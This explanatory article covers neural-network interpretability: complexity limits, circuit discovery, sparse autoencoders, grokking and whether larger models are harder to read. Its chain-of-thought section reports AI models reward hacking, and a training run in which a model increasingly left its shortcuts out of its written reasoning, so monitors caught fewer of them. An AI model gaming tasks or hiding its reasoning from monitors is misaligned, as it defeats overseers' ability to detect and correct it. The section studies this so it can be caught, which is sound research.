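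No question is easier for networks than for the other models, which fits the common view that networks are harder to interpret. But computing time is only loosely related to readability. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, and counting completions is hard even for a single linear unit whose weights anyone can read. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

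Size matters when the method is to try every possibility. A form with 100 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about 10^30 ways, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Depth is not necessary for hardness, because all the results for networks hold with only a few layers. A finer analysis does separate shallow networks from deep ones. Finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights have few digits and that no two levels of a certain hierarchy of complexity classes coincide.

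### Finding circuits

To learn how a network reaches its output, researchers often look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard this search is. One version of the problem is to find a small circuit that gives the same output as the whole network for a given input. A network with 100 hidden units has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten units, and one with 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10^23. Many circuit problems are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or worse, so no known method always avoids searching an enormous number of possibilities. Many remain hard even in shallow networks, or when an approximate answer is enough.

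Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that are still worth solving. One is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it. A researcher can list the network's units in any order and remove them from the front of the list. If the network gives the right output with no units removed but not with all of them removed, then at some point removing one more unit breaks a working circuit. By repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find such a point among a million units in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may still include many units that contribute nothing, which is why it is much easier to find than the smallest one.

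Some researchers use exact methods, despite the computation they require, because they want certainty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how network verification can certify that a given circuit remains faithful when the input changes slightly. Such guarantees are possible for particular circuits because the hardness results concern the worst case.

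### Worst cases and an open problem

A problem counts as hard in complexity theory if every method becomes slow on at least some cases as the cases grow. In the proofs, these cases are networks built to encode logic puzzles. Networks trained to recognise images or predict text may be much easier to analyse, or just as hard. Complexity theory does not settle which, and the aircraft networks included examples of both.

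The hardness also depends on P not being equal to NP. If the two are equal, every NP-complete problem can be solved efficiently, and so can the coNP and Σ₂ᵖ problems in the table. Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it.

If the expectation is right, the limits apply to machines as much as to people. Søgaard's finding about size depends on how much a reader can remember, so a computer with more memory can get around it. But more memory alone would not let a computer, or an AI system assigned to explain other AI systems, avoid an exponential search. Both could still succeed on cases easier than the worst ones, or settle for answers without a guarantee.

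### Yampolskiy's argument

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that certain decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as programs for noughts and crosses, are explainable.

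The main example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is useless to the applicant. According to Yampolskiy, one that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

Whether a short explanation is inaccurate depends on what it is supposed to explain. Suppose a bank adds up a score from 100 facts about an applicant and rejects anyone below zero. The applicant's missed payments contribute −60 and existing debts −50, and the other 98 facts could never add more than 80. The score is then at most −30 whatever those facts are. "Your missed payments and debts were enough for a rejection" is therefore a short and completely accurate explanation of the decision, though it does not give the exact score. Not every decision has such a short reason,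 and finding one in a network may take a very long time, but one can exist even when all 100 inputs contribute to the score.

Yampolskiy supports the general claim with the counting argument, treating explanation as lossless compression. Some strings are incompressible, but the argument also requires a reason to think that the decisions of advanced AI are among them and that people need the whole string. Yampolskiy argues that if an AI system restricted itself to decisions it could explain, its decisions would be worse. That is true of some tasks, but on the FICO credit data a small decision tree predicted defaults about as well as a neural network.

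Another part of the argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Yampolskiy maps decisions onto conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But when a network produces an output for a given input, that fact is always provable, because the calculation is finite and the record of it is a proof. The theorem could matter for the separate question of whether a decision was correct. Yampolskiy's example is a chess program's queen sacrifice, which is justified because it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player can follow that justification without knowing how the program found the move.

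The argument for incomprehensibility relies on differences in ability. Yampolskiy predicts a barrier to understanding any concept that would require an IQ above 250, and compares a superintelligence explaining itself to a scientist explaining quantum physics to a small child. There may well be explanations that no one person can grasp unaided. But people often work in teams and with computers, as mathematicians did on the four-colour theorem, and they can understand a long explanation one part at a time. Yampolskiy also concedes that humans might in theory follow such explanations given infinite time, which makes this barrier a practical one.

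The remaining argument depends on the words "100% accurate" and "completely". Yampolskiy defends this high standard by saying there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". That is true for some purposes, such as ruling out a rare disaster, when an engineer cannot ignore an explanation's small errors. But a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis can usually ignore them.

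### Wolfram and computational irreducibility

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram connects machine learning to computational irreducibility, which means there is no shortcut to finding a process's result.

Wolfram is known for studying this in rows of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule. Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. If the pattern starts from a single on cell, there is a shortcut for working out a later row without computing every row before it. After n steps, only every second cell in the pattern can be on, and these cells can be numbered from 0 to n. Cell k is on exactly when n, written as a sum of distinct powers of two, includes every power in the same kind of sum for k. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, cell 8 is on after 1,000 steps and cell 16 is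 off.

Rule 30 looks almost as simple. A cell is on at the next step if exactly one of two things is true now: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on. The first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the middle column soon looks random. Rule 30 is Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process. The two rules are about equally long, so knowing that a rule is short is not enough to tell whether there is a shortcut to its results.

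Wolfram built minimal models of machine learning from simple rules of this kind and found that they too can learn. Wolfram Media's page for his essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* describes machine learning as "sampling complexity" instead of relying on carefully engineered structures. If training just picks out whichever complicated process happens to give good answers, there may be no reason for that process to have parts people can describe.

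That conclusion needs two premises. The first is that trained networks are irreducible. Nobody has proved this for a language model. Networks that still perform well after losing most of their parameters are evidence against a strong version of it, because most of their original calculation wasn't needed to get nearly the same results. Wolfram's minimal models show that learning is possible without a design that people can follow, but they don't show how much order training produces in much larger networks.

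The other premise, that people cannot understand an irreducible process, is too strong. Even Rule 30 has regularities that anyone can prove. For example, the leftmost cell of its pattern is always on, because at the previous step that cell and its left neighbour were off and its right neighbour was on. This can be known for the millionth step without running the rule. Irreducibility prevents people from predicting every detail, but they may still learn a great deal about what the process will and will not do.

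Having to run a network to learn its output is hardly an obstacle when the network labels one image and stops, because a run takes a fraction of a second. Irreducibility matters more for a language model that writes thousands of tokens in a row. Even someone who understands how the model chooses each token may have no way to know exactly what it will write except by running it.

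## How researchers look inside a network and check what they find

The limits that mathematicians have proved do not prevent researchers from looking inside a particular network to study what it learned in training. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They cite Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has the machine code but not the source code.

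Most of the tools work on activations, the numbers that a network's units output while it processes an input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change.

### Features that share neurons

Researchers can label some neurons by finding out what each one responds to. In 2015 and 2016, for example, they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several things that people see as unrelated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such neurons polysemantic in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety.

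The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons give a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. A network that needs three features can place them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

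C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives the feature's reading. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so all three are correct. If A and B are both active, the activations are the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1.

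| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all three are active they cancel out, and the network cannot tell this case from one where nothing is active.

Sharing works well if the features are rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with an active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit a great many directions that are nearly at right angles and interfere with each other much less than these three do.

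In the example, the first neuron's value depends on all three features, so no single label fits it, although each feature has a clear direction. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features, and they list representations that do not follow the pattern of one direction per feature.

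### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They run labelled inputs, such as sentences marked true or false, through the network, record the activations in one layer, and fit a formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts the labels. This gives them a direction in the activations and a score for how well it predicts the labels.

The nine-parameter network for "exclusive or" has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. A probe on the hidden units can detect when both inputs are on, because h2 is 1 only in that case. When only one input is on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 whichever input it is, so the hidden units no longer contain the information a probe would need to identify it.

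A successful probe is harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1), and gives it an output weight of zero. A probe can now detect perfectly whether x1 is on, but h3 has no effect on the network's output. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, warns that a probe's high accuracy does not show that later computations use the information, and that the probe may extract it in a way unrelated to how the network works. A probe that seems to detect deception in a language model may therefore be detecting something that does not affect what the model does.

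### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers change the component and see what happens to the output. In ablation, they set its activation to zero or to its average. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs that differ in some respect, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and let the rest of the calculation continue. For each component they get a number:

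effect = score of the normal run − score of the run with the replaced activation

When both inputs are on, the "exclusive or" network has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and its output is 0. Replacing h2 with 0, its value from a run with one input on, raises the output to 2. This is direct evidence that h2 switches the output off.

However, the result depends on the replacement value. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25, and replacing h2 with that average gives an output of 1.5 instead of 2. Patching in h1 from a run with one input on gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the intact network never outputs for any of the four inputs. So a large effect may show how the network behaves in a state it never enters on its own.

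Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake. If two components carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. In a related problem called the hydra effect, later parts of a language model can make up for the loss when researchers disable an earlier part.

Large networks have too many parts to test by hand. A 2023 method, Automatic Circuit Discovery, works backwards from the output. It patches one connection at a time, replacing its value with the value from a run on a different input, and deletes the connection if the effect is below a threshold. It has to run the network again for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects at once. For each connection, it multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the connection's value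 by the difference in that value between the two runs.

Those estimates can miss an effect. In the small network with x1 on and x2 off, if only h2 received the signal that x2 was on, h2 would rise from 0 to 1 and the output would fall from 1 to −1. But the estimated effect is zero, because the sum inside h2 starts at exactly 0, where software normally takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0. Researchers often accept such risks for the sake of speed, since finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in the worst case.

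### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use patching to test whether a part of a network matters, but they must first choose the parts. If features overlap, single neurons are a poor choice. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into features.

Researchers collect activations from one place in the network while it processes a large body of text. They then train a second, smaller network with two halves. The encoder turns each list of activations h into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

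‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes most entries zero for any given input, so a handful of directions has to account for each list of activations. To label an entry, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way.

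The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder's value is 0.9. Some versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

A more serious problem is that the dictionary with the lowest penalty may not contain the features the network actually uses. In the example above, describing A and B together takes two entries of size 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But their sum, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1, so a larger dictionary with a separate entry for "A and B" could describe the same activations with a penalty of only λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the combined entry, even though the network had no such feature.

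Barez and colleagues list other failures seen in practice. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features in the dictionary may almost never become active. A general feature may also fail to respond because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S might stay at zero on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. When researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, but rare ones vary, so finding a rare feature in a single autoencoder is weak evidence that it belongs to the network.

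### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not explain how a network gets from one to the next. In transformers, researchers can use the fact that each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream:

total after layer n = input + everything that layers 1 to n have added

Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons, which are built like the "exclusive or" network, transform the information at each position.

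In 2021 researchers found a simple circuit in a two-layer transformer that had only attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Lena Okafor" and later contains "Lena" again. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each word to the position after it, so the position of "Okafor" also records that the previous word was "Lena". At the second "Lena", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, finds that position and raises the score of the word there, so the model predicts "Okafor". Disabling induction heads makes the model worse at this kind of copying. In larger models more components take part, but the principle is the same.

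Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more general method in 2025, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at each layer and predicts what the multilayer perceptrons in that layer and later ones will add, using only a few active features.
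2. They make a copy of the model in which these predictions replace the perceptrons.
3. They run the prompt, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output, and drop the small contributions.

The resulting graph links the words of the prompt to the predicted word through features with readable labels. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word it came from.

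The corrections also call for caution. With them, the copy matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt however poor the transcoder is, because they make up for whatever it gets wrong. Testing the copy without corrections is more informative. The method also takes a lot of computing. Training the transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, took roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

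### A network explained almost completely

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A standard version of the task uses p = 113.

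The network had one layer, and nobody had told it how to add. It had learned to turn numbers into angles, add the angles, and turn the result back into a number. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) sets out the formulas. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with identities familiar from school trigonometry:

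cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it uses a third identity of the same kind to compute a score, cos(w(a + b − c)), for every possible answer c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 100 + 50, the remainder after division by 113 is 37. At frequency 1, each unit is an angle of about 3.19 degrees, so the wrong answer 38 scores cos(3.19°) = 0.998, which is almost as high as the right one. The network gets round this by using several frequencies and adding up the scores. With frequencies 1 and 40, for example, the scores would be:

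| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 38 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| 40 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.911 |
| 85 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.108 |

The answer 40 still comes close, and adding further frequencies would separate it from 37 more clearly.

This explanation also accounts for grokking, the sudden late improvement on new examples. Nanda and colleagues used their findings to measure how much of the trigonometric method was present during training. They distinguished three phases: memorising the answers, forming the circuit, and cleaning up the memorised answers. The circuit grew gradually and was in place before performance jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which act as noise that hampers the general method until training removes them. For this network at least,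 researchers have reduced what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

"Almost completely" is still the right description, because *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) isolates the part of the network's output that comes from the trigonometric method but only hypothesises that this method and memorisation are the only two kinds of circuit that matter for the loss. The explanation also does not apply to every network that can add. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), researchers call the trigonometric method the "clock" and have found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza", or run several methods in parallel.

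The mathematician Jun-Yong Park points out in *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure (patterns built from waves). They also knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute. Nobody has defined the right answer for much of what a chatbot does, such as choosing a tone for a reply.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

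For language models, the results of 2025 and 2026 are much less complete. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the perceptrons in an 18-layer transformer with transcoder predictions, without corrections, the copy's most likely next word matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The test covered only one word at a time. If matches on successive words were independent, which they probably are not, the two models would agree on a ten-word continuation about once in a thousand tries.

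Researchers who look for a circuit behind one chosen behaviour do better. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour. Variance is an average of squared differences, so the remaining errors are larger than these percentages suggest. If a circuit explains 70% of the variance, the typical error is still √0.3, or about 55%, of what it would be from always guessing the average.

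Neither figure is a share of everything a frontier model does. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on a model as large as GPT-4, but a dictionary of features does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they understand. Barez and colleagues list the accuracy of transcoders on large models as an open question. They add that existing work often reports carefully chosen examples, or behaviours on which a method performs well, and may leave out its failures. The published percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a behaviour chosen at random. Transcoders, for instance, work better on factual recall and syntax than on arithmetic or complex reasoning.

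Some researchers try to build networks that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey reports, trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. When fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller, and ablation confirmed that they were necessary and sufficient for those tasks. These networks need far more computation to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The approach also does not explain networks already in use.

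### Testing an explanation

A plausible label on a graph may still be wrong, so researchers also need to test their explanations. In the strongest tests, they use an explanation to predict what a change to the network will do, then make the change and check the result. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

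Suppose someone proposes that h1 in the "exclusive or" network counts the inputs that are on. If so, swapping its value when only x1 is on with its value when only x2 is on should leave the output at 1, and it does. Someone else might propose that h1 only detects whether any input is on. If so, replacing its value when both inputs are on with its value when only one is on should leave the output at 0. The output changes to −1 instead, so the second proposal is false.

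Researchers also measure necessity, the share of performance lost when they disable a circuit, and sufficiency, the share kept when they disable everything else. Both measures depend on which inputs the researchers test. Without h2, the small network still gives the right answer on three of its four inputs, so h2 is only 25% necessary. If they tested only the input where x1 and x2 are both on, h2 would be 100% necessary. A claim that a circuit accounts for 70% of a behaviour therefore means little without knowing which inputs the researchers tested.

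Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations by how accurately they assign causes, how much of the behaviour they cover, how stable they are, whether they pass causal tests, and whether people can understand and use them. These standards can conflict, since adding components to a circuit may improve its coverage but make it harder to follow. A vivid explanation may also persuade people more than its accuracy warrants, and Barez and colleagues complain that researchers pay more attention to how understandable explanations are than to how faithful they are.

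### When several explanations fit

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, more than one explanation met the field's criteria. Different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could pass the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

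The nine-parameter network shows how this can happen. One explanation is that it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The quantity h1 − h2 is 1 whenever at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, and the output can be written as (h1 − h2) − h2. So another explanation, which involves no counting, is that the network checks whether at least one input is on and subtracts 1 if both are. Changing h1 − h2 while holding h2 fixed gives exactly the result that the second explanation predicts, and the first explanation passes its own tests just as well.

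In this case the ambiguity does little harm, because the two accounts are the same arithmetic grouped differently and make the same predictions for every input. Ambiguity between circuits is more worrying. If two different sets of components can each produce a behaviour, an engineer who finds and removes one may wrongly conclude that the behaviour is gone. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusals. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that affects how likely they are to refuse a request, but this does not show that the direction is the only way the models represent refusal.

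The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to find *the* algorithm inside a network. It is weaker support for the claim that networks are unknowable, since a person can know what all the surviving explanations agree on and look for further tests to tell them apart. The ambiguity also does not come from size, because Méloux and colleagues found it in networks small enough to examine exhaustively.

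### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is far easier than tracing a circuit, but the text is an output of the network and may not match the computation that produces the answer.

A model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's models often wrote plainly in their reasoning that they intended to subvert a task. A second model that read this reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the actions and outputs. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers leave open whether the reasoning is complete, and it may omit a significant part of what leads to an answer.

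Asking a model about itself does not establish how it works. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. But in another study, models predicted their own sampling temperature, which sets how random their word choices are, no better than they predicted that of other models. AI agents given tools that translate activations into words also predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than they did from the transcript alone.

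Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning text. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

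Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving better. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. It would still have mentioned about 800, so the reasoning remained worth reading, but it had become much less safe to assume that the model had taken no shortcut when it mentioned none.

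This was a small run, and no part of it went into a released model. Google compared it with a similar run that did not expose the reasoning to the same pressure. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that even weaker Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's models, so capability alone does not explain the problem.

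The network in Google's run stayed the same size from the first measurement to the last. Its reasoning became a poorer guide to its behaviour because the training acted on the reasoning itself. Engineers can avoid training the reasoning this way without making the model smaller.

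## Whether larger models are harder to interpret

Researchers have generally expected networks to become harder to interpret as they grow. The simplest reason is that larger networks have more parts to examine. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that a transformer with 70 billion parameters has thousands of attention heads across dozens of layers. Another reason is that features can overlap in the same neurons. Anthropic (2022) observed that neurons sometimes match clean features of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Larger models may also spread each computation over more of their parts. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, cites a 2025 finding that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate.

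Overlap doesn't necessarily increase with size, though. Three features have to share two neurons, but with a third neuron each could have its own. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a big enough network doesn't need to compress what it stores. But larger models usually train on more text and learn more features from it, so whether overlap increases depends on whether the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons.

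A larger model could be harder to interpret because each part is harder to understand, or only because it has more parts. If the number of parts is the problem, it also matters whether AI systems can interpret them.

### Counting the heads behind a task

In an early test in 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques still worked at that size, but the team only partly understood what the components they found did. A result from one model cannot establish a trend, and Venkatesh objects that earlier work on large models did not control for the models' design.

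Venkatesh compared six models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. The test removed attention heads, starting with the most important, until a model's performance on a task had fallen by 80%.

To move information between positions in a text, a head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position's value gets:

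output = weight₁ · value₁ + weight₂ · value₂ + …

The weights add up to 1. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values, which is called multi-head attention. Qwen2.5 saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Each layer of the largest Qwen2.5 model has 28 heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

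One of the three tasks was to complete sentences like "After Lena and Omar reached the office, Omar gave the keys to", where the answer is Lena. Another was to continue random sequences in which a pair of tokens repeats, which is what induction heads do. The third was to recall facts. Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it could recall, and also on just the facts that every model in its family could recall.

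| Model | Heads in total | Names | Induction | Shared facts | All facts it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 144 | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

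Size had no consistent effect within Pythia. The number of heads behind induction rose from 22 to 28, but their share of all heads fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. The number of heads behind factual recall fell and then rose for shared facts, but fell from 135 to 4 for all the facts a model knew. In Qwen2.5, removing a single head was enough for two of the tasks at every size. Venkatesh concludes that the attention design matters more than the parameter count. Most of the largest models in use already share keys and values in a similar way to Qwen2.5, so Venkatesh thinks they may be easier to study than people assume.

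The comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention design, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The two families also differ in their training data, training methods and tokenization. Isolating that effect would require comparing two models that differ only in how their attention heads share keys and values.

It is also unclear whether one removal means the same thing in both families. Venkatesh writes that removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. If each shared set counts as one removal, six removals in the largest Qwen2.5 model could disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in the largest Pythia model. The paper also gives two different counts for factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, one removal in its results table and eight in its text.

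A low count may also be a sign of fragility. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the head whose removal did the most damage, for both names and facts, was in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so removing a head there could spoil almost any task without showing how the model recalls facts. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. A more useful control would be to remove the same first-layer head and test unrelated abilities. If those collapsed too, the head would be a general weak point and not a circuit for recalling facts.

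Even a perfect count of this kind would not measure how much there is to explain. Suppose ten heads work in a chain, each doing something different. Removing any one breaks the chain, so the count is 1, but an explanation has to cover all ten. If ten heads instead all do the same thing and any one of them is enough, the count is at least 8, but one explanation covers them all.

Venkatesh's results still count against the view that size alone determines how hard a model is to interpret. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer removals than one with 1.4 billion on all three tasks.

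### Models built to be read

If design and training matter this much, engineers might build large models that are easier to interpret from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report an attempt by the company Guide Labs. The team extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. It then built language models with an extra layer, just before the point where the model scores the possible words, and trained them to route their predictions through the labelled concepts. The contributions in this layer simply add up:

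score of a word = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything unnamed

Suppose the word "verdict" gets a score of 5, of which 3 comes from a concept for criminal trials, 0.5 from a concept for newspaper reports and 1.5 from the unnamed part. The named concepts then account for 70% of the score. An engineer can also predict that switching off the concept for criminal trials will lower the score to exactly 2.

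The team trained models of this kind with amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about a thousand, and tracked four measures of interpretability. Models trained with more computation predicted the concepts in a text more accurately and kept the named and unnamed parts more distinct. They also based more of each prediction on named concepts, and their internal directions for the concepts matched the human labels more closely. This held both for models that predict the next token and for diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The concept layer made the models slightly worse at prediction, but the effect did not grow with scale.

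The largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the computation differed, the gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance. The comparison across scales is better evidence that the reduction is small.

Guide Labs designed the four measures itself and has a commercial interest in the results. The measures are also close to what the training rewards. A model trained to predict concept labels will normally get better at it with more computation, just as it gets better at predicting words. The improvement shows that larger models can learn to be readable in this particular way, but it is not evidence that ordinary models become more readable as they grow.

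The readable part, the concept layer, also holds only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the company expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. The other 96% work out which concepts apply to a text, and the sum above does not explain how. If the model mistakes a joke for a threat, an engineer can see that the concept for threats was active and switch it off, but finding out why it became active would take the same methods as for any other network. Some of every prediction may also still pass through the unnamed part.

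In the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, most weights are exactly zero, so the parameter count is much larger than the number of working connections. If fewer than 1% of a billion weights are nonzero, there are fewer than 10 million connections to trace. These networks are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so larger ones do seem harder to interpret when size is measured by nonzero weights.

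### Whether each neuron is readable

Both of these approaches assume that ordinary networks are too tangled to read as they are. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire challenged that assumption in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped create the view he was challenging when he and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense.

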